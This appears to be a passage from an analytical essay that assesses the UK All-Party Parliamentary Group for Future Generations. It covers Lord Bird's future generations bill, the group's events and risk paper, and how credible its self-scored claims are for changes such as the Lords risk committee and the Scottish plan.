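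Peers who welcomed the Bill's aims made some of the most practical criticisms, and they disagreed with one another. Lord Aberdare, a trustee of the National Library of Wales, said the library had found the Welsh act useful but that the results so far were "relatively modest". He wanted the British law, like the Welsh one, to apply to a limited number of bodies at first. Lord Walney warned that impact assessments often create paperwork without improving decisions. Lord Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice, wanted firmer law, because the Welsh duties were perhaps too vague to enforce and lacked a proper enforcement mechanism. The Bill had no committee stage, so the Lords never had to choose between a lighter version and a stricter one.

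### How much came from the 2018 paper?

CSER introduced its copy of Geraghty's article by saying that the Bill "draws on CSER research", including the 2018 paper. The table compares the paper's recommendations with the 2021 Bill as Bird's notes describe it.

| Paper | Bill | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Joint committee to check every government bill | Joint committee that chooses which bills to examine | Close |
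| A note on the long-term risks of each government bill | 25-year assessment of any public body's change in policy or spending | Partial; the Bill is much broader |
| Explicit mandate to consider existential risks from technology | Report on severe, global and emerging risks, without naming technology | Partial |
| Expert panel drawn from futures research institutes | Citizens' panel of 50 people | Slight |
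| Intergenerational rights in a British Bill of Rights | Legal duties on public bodies | Slight |
| No substantive powers at first | Commission that can investigate and go to court | Opposite |

The joint committee is the best evidence for CSER's claim, because the idea cannot have come from Wales, whose parliament has only one chamber. Peers also knew of the paper. In the 2020 debate, Baroness Massey cited its proposal for intergenerational rights and described the paper as a CSER report. But the Joint Committee on Human Rights was an obvious model for anyone proposing such a committee. Bird told the Lords that he had "nicked" the Bill from Wales, and his notes cite the political theorist Dennis Thompson but not Jones.

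Jones and colleagues warned against giving such a body strong powers at the start, but the Bill did so with its proposed Commission. Ministers objected to those powers before the Commission existed, which supports the warning. But True also objected to creating any new public body, so a purely advisory commission might also have failed.

### Proposals since the Bill

Just before the 2024 general election, the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons select committees, published *Promoting National Strategy*. The report recommended an annual report on long-term trends, intergenerational impact assessments and a new Committee for the Future, according to SOIF's *Politicians, Future Generations and protecting Democracy*, by a specialist adviser to the inquiry. These recommendations resemble parts of Bird's Bill but don't include its Commission or a role for the courts,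 and they are closer to what Jones and her co-authors had advised.

Labour, which had promised a future generations law in its 2019 manifesto, won the election. In a 2025 report for the Fairness Foundation, *How and why UK politics must embrace long-termism*, Sangha described the new government as broadly supportive of long-term thinking but found that laws to protect future generations were mostly absent. Sangha recommended a British future generations commissioner and a national dialogue on the future, like the one Wales held before its act. In March 2026 campaigners were still asking for a parliamentary committee.

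## What did the group investigate, and what did its work change?

The group studied dangerous technologies, short-term thinking in government and Britain's preparations for disasters. Its secretariat says it contributed to four changes: a House of Lords committee on risk, a government review of how officials assess national risks, a Scottish plan to legislate for future generations, and a foresight group in Ukraine's parliament. All four came after March 2019, when Hilton and Baylon took over from Stokes and Jones.

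### Events on technological risk

In 2018 the student secretariat ran a series of events called "Managing Technological Risk", whose subjects closely followed the dangers listed in the 2018 paper. The first event, on 5 June, was about long failures of power and other infrastructure. CSER's summary lists possible causes, including cyber-attacks, the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and terrorism, such as a 1996 IRA plot against six substations serving London. Later events covered AI, pandemics, environmental resources and nuclear weapons.

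At the AI event in July, which CSER also summarised, the speakers disagreed about where the technology was heading. Edward Felten, a computer scientist who had advised the Obama White House, expected narrow systems to improve steadily and cause a series of small shocks. He worried that people would build systems too complex to understand or secure, or use them for war and surveillance. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, saw a real chance that machines with superior general intelligence would emerge within decades, and thought research on controlling them had too few resources. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath, expected AI to increase inequality by making individual skills less valuable.

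Shahar Avin of CSER gave the most practical advice for legislators. A government could try to regulate algorithms, hardware, data or the people with the skills to build AI. Avin thought that algorithms would spread regardless of the law, but that hardware was far easier to control because a few countries have most of it. The obstacle was that governments knew very little about what people were using the hardware for.

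The group's choice of subjects looks good in hindsight. In November 2018 it held an event on whether the UK was prepared for a global pandemic, announced in CSER's *APPG Future Generations* (2019). On 21 January 2020, ten days before Britain confirmed its first cases of Covid-19, it held a closed briefing on biosecurity with POST, Parliament's science and technology office. POST's *Event summary future biosecurity risks* contains notes from the briefing. But few parliamentarians had attended the 2018 events, and by late January 2020 it was too late for a briefing to improve the country's preparations.

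### An inquiry without a report

The group's largest research project, an inquiry into long-termism in policy-making, began with a round-table in September 2019. The call for evidence, APPG for Future Generations' *Inquiry into Long-Termism Into Policymaking*, set out four questions: how far a lack of long-term thinking is a problem, what causes it, where governments have planned well or badly, and how they could do better. Charalambous chaired a steering committee of five MPs and three or four peers. Baylon led the work of choosing speakers and drafting.

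The group attracted prominent witnesses even though it had no power to summon anyone. They included former heads of the Civil Service, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, a former ambassador to NATO, the Nobel prize-winning economist Angus Deaton and Michael Marmot, who studies health inequalities. By August 2020, eight MPs and 17 peers had attended at least one session, and the secretariat had also interviewed nine experts.

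The secretariat planned to publish in the first quarter of 2021, although it was accepting written evidence until 1 March. It then extended the inquiry to hear more speakers. It missed all five of its 2020–21 targets that depended on the inquiry: publication, a Commons debate, national press coverage, a meeting with the Cabinet Office, and the government's adoption of at least one idea.

The report was still unpublished in December 2025. Hilton, who posts on the EA Forum as weeatquince, said in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (2025) that a nearly final draft had "very good content" but was out of date and needed rewriting. Baylon planned to return to it within a few months. Hilton and Baylon did use some of the evidence in a paper about risk.

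### The paper on risk management

Hilton and Baylon launched *Risk management in the UK* in February 2021. They had interviewed 12 current and former civil servants, mostly in 2019, from departments including the Cabinet Office, the Ministry of Defence and Public Health England. Charalambous and Graham Stuart, a Conservative MP, wrote forewords. Hilton and Baylon did the work as research affiliates of CSER with a separate grant, so the paper is as much the centre's work as the group's.

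The paper criticised the government's reliance on "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which describe a bad but plausible version of each risk, and its habit of looking only two years ahead. *Lessons for a UK Future Generations Bill*, a 2019 briefing for the group's members, had already criticised the two-year horizon before the pandemic and proposed at least 25 years. It also objected that no minister was responsible for long-term risks. It referred readers to an earlier POST report for more on the problem, so the group was not the first to raise it.

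Brian and Hilton list 32 people at the launch: nine MPs, 14 peers, and nine officials and parliamentary staff. When Founders Pledge recommended the group to donors, it described these attendees as "32 parliamentarians, as well as civil servants", although only 23 were MPs or peers.

The secretariat also ran a pilot of FutureCheck with the School of International Futures. Members of the public looked for long-term effects of proposed laws and suggested questions and amendments to parliamentarians. This was a small, unofficial version of the checking that Jones and her co-authors wanted a joint committee to do. It took up 2.5 per cent of staff time in 2020–21.

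### The secretariat's own measurements

The group grew from 23 members in March 2019 to 108 in June 2021, including 38 from Labour and 29 Conservatives. That was about 7.5 per cent of all MPs and peers, short of its 10 per cent target. Membership requires little, though, and the secretariat counted only seven MPs and at least four peers as willing to actively champion the cause. In the 13 months to June 2021, it spent £63,500 and met 59 per cent of its targets, short of the 80 per cent it had aimed for.

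The group also counted how often speakers in Parliament used the phrase "future generations", and found that by 2021 they used it 3.6 times as often as in 2013. Some of that increase came from the group's own work. It drafted words for Wera Hobhouse, a Liberal Democrat MP and vice-chair of the group, to use in a debate in May 2021, and every debate on Bird's Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill added to the count because the bill's title contains the phrase.

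Brian and Hilton put the cost of a major policy success at about £35,000, apparently by dividing the £101,500 the secretariat had spent since March 2019 by the three successes it claimed: the Lords committee, the risk review and the Scottish plan. But the staff were working for less than they could have earned elsewhere. Hilton's *APPG on Future Generations impact report*, published as weeatquince (2020) and covering the first 15 months, estimated their real cost at about £80,000 instead of £38,000. That correction alone raises the cost of each success to about £48,000. Both figures assume that each success was entirely the group's doing, which the secretariat itself did not believe.

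To judge the group's contribution, the secretariat rated the importance of each change and gave it two percentages. "Attribution" is the group's share of all the useful work outside organisations did to bring about the change, so all the organisations' shares add up to 100 per cent. "Counterfactual" is the probability that the change would not have happened without the group. If ten organisations each took one of ten equally demanding and necessary steps, each would score 10 per cent for attribution and 100 per cent for counterfactual.

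| Change | Importance, 2021 and 2025 | Attribution, 2021 and 2025 | Counterfactual, 2021 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of risk assessment | High, then medium | 85%, then 50% | 67%, then 67% |
| Scottish plan | Medium, then low | 95%, then 45% | 95%, then 95% |

In 2025 Hilton scored the Lords committee and the risk review together, so the later figures in the first row cover both.

These numbers are weak evidence. The people who chose them also decided which changes to count. They knew their own efforts in detail, other organisations' efforts only in part, and the government's private reasons hardly at all. They also depended on grants for their salaries, and the 2021 report was partly meant to show funders what the group could do. In a survey of their contacts, everyone who replied thought the group had helped their work, but the secretariat had chosen whom to ask, and percentages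 such as 27, 64 and 73 suggest only about 11 replies.

Hilton was nevertheless more candid than people usually are about their own work. The 2020 report stated that the group had "not yet led to any concrete changes in UK policy or law". The 2021 report described the group's part in a UN plan for future generations as negligible, and said that later results might be less impressive. After four years, the organisation went back and halved its own scores.

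### The Lords committee on risk

Hilton claimed in a 2020 report that the group, "working with Lord Rees" and 16 other members, had led the House of Lords to set up a year-long committee on risk, and that nobody else had been calling for one. The retrospective wrongly says that the committee was confirmed in April 2020. The Lords Liaison Committee, which recommends subjects for new committees, only shortlisted Rees's proposal on 17 June, according to its *Decisions document* (2020). Peers had put forward 24 proposals, according to Hansard (2020). The House appointed the committee on 15 October.

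Rees argued for the proposal on 13 July, in a session transcribed in the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Special inquiry committee proposals 2020-21* (2020). He pointed out that the national risk register's forecast for a new virus had been at most 100 deaths. He called the government's actual spending on prevention and preparation "peanuts" and argued that it should be billions or tens of billions of pounds, based on multiplying the probability of such disasters by the damage they would do, as an insurer does to set a premium.

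He said that 21 peers were interested, but did not mention the group. If the 16 members in Hilton's account were among them, the group provided most of the support, and the secretariat may well have helped to gather it. But Rees had co-founded a research centre on these risks, and in the middle of a pandemic he probably did not need the group to give him the idea. In Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), the minister who answered the debate on the committee's report credited Rees with having "fathered" it. Founders Pledge says that the group "supported" Rees's call for a committee, which fits the evidence better than Hilton's wording.

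The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning took evidence from 85 witnesses and had access to a restricted version of the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's main list of dangers. An APPG could not have demanded that access. The committee's report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), found the assessment too secretive, poor at handling long-term and connected risks, and biased against unlikely but severe ones. The committee also finished in 14 months, while the group's own inquiry never produced a report, so helping Rees was probably a better use of the secretariat's time than collecting evidence itself.

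Hilton's retrospective describes the government's response as positive on many points. Yet in January 2026 the Lords appointed another committee, on national resilience, with a deadline of 30 November. Hazards Forum (2026) lists connected risks and involving the whole of society among the committee's subjects, both central to the 2021 report.

### The review of risk assessment

In March 2021 the government published its Integrated Review of security, defence and foreign policy, which promised "to review our approach to risk assessment". Brian and Hilton offer two main pieces of evidence that the secretariat's paper contributed. Cabinet Office staff had emailed them in November 2020 to say that a review of the method was coming, and the Deputy National Security Adviser later sent Hilton a letter of thanks saying that the work had contributed to the Integrated Review. The letter is stronger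 evidence than most advocates get, though officials have little reason to withhold thanks.

The official record makes it less likely that the review depended on the group. In July 2020, at the session where Rees spoke, Earl Howe, then deputy leader of the Lords and a member of the government, said that the Integrated Review would look at the risk assessment process. That was four months before the email and seven before the paper's launch. Howe added that the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy had just questioned senior officials about the latest assessment. Before writing the paper, Brian and Hilton would have put the chance of a review happening anyway at under 10 per cent, but they raised it to about a third because success had come so easily. Given Howe's statement, a third still looks low. The paper is more likely to have influenced what the review considered than whether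 it happened.

By December 2025 the public risk register covered the next five years, instead of two, for some risks and relied less on worst-case scenarios. Both changes matched the paper's criticisms. The register still left out the risk from AI, which other government documents discussed, and some very unlikely disasters, such as a supervolcanic eruption. The government had created new senior posts for resilience but given them no statutory powers. Hilton found no sign that it had kept a 2023 promise to let outside experts challenge the assessment, and the Treasury had not publicly changed its spending rules to favour long-term resilience.

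It is hard to say how much of this progress came from the paper. The Lords committee, which had much more authority, had criticised the same assessment, and the government had commissioned its own research from the Royal Academy of Engineering. A think-tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), had pressed for similar reforms, partly through *Future Proof*, a 2021 report to which Hilton contributed. Hilton cited CLTR's work when cutting the group's share of the credit to 50 per cent.

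### The Scottish plan

The secretariat's role is clearest in the early work towards a future generations law for Scotland. After one of the group's events, the secretariat learned that Philippa Whitford, a Scottish National Party (SNP) MP, wanted such a law. It introduced her to Sophie Howe, the Welsh commissioner, and helped draft a resolution, which the SNP conference passed by a large majority in November 2020. It then brought Whitford together with charities, including Oxfam Scotland and Carnegie UK, whose support might help get the plan into the party's manifesto.

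The manifesto promised a Wellbeing and Sustainable Development Bill, which would make Scottish public bodies consider the long-term consequences of their decisions. Brian and Hilton date the manifesto to April 2020, but they must mean April 2021, since it followed the conference resolution and was written for the May 2021 Scottish election. After that election, two Green members joined the government, and Brian and Hilton reported that one of them, Patrick Harvie, was responsible for appointing a future generations commissioner.

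An attribution score of 95 per cent was hard to defend even in 2021. Brian and Hilton knew that other organisations were campaigning for sustainable development, and believed those organisations had persuaded the SNP to drop "Future Generations" from the bill's title. Those campaigners might have won a similar promise without Whitford's resolution. Hilton later cut the attribution score to 45 per cent because others had kept up the pressure since 2021, but left the counterfactual score at 95. The counterfactual score is defensible if it covers only the resolution and the wording it put into the manifesto, but much less so if it covers a Scottish law on sustainable development in general.

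No such law had passed by December 2025. In a 2023 consultation, most respondents supported a duty on public bodies to think about the long term, but they were divided on whether Scotland needed a commissioner. The government also proposed to make wellbeing "now and in the future" the central purpose of its National Performance Framework, which guides policy but does not legally bind public bodies. Sarah Boyack, a member of the Scottish Parliament, introduced her own bill, which Hilton thought unlikely to pass before the 2026 election. A new commissioner was still possible, but "somewhat unlikely".

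### The foresight group in Ukraine

In May 2022 members of the Ukrainian Parliament set up a cross-party union on strategic foresight. Hilton's retrospective lists this as the "key impact" of the period when Baylon, who worked for the group one day a week, was taking over the secretariat, but does not explain what the group did to bring it about. APPG for Future Generations' *Our research* describes the union, chaired by two Ukrainian MPs, as a partner in the Ukraine 2040 scenarios, and says the United Nations Development Programme strongly supported the project. This is good evidence that the group and the union worked together, but not that the group created the union or that the MPs would not have formed one without its help.

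The union was still working with senior Ukrainian politicians in September 2024. The Ukrainian Parliament had planned to test policies against the scenarios, but Hilton does not name any policy that changed as a result. Hilton was not involved in the Ukrainian work and did not score it.
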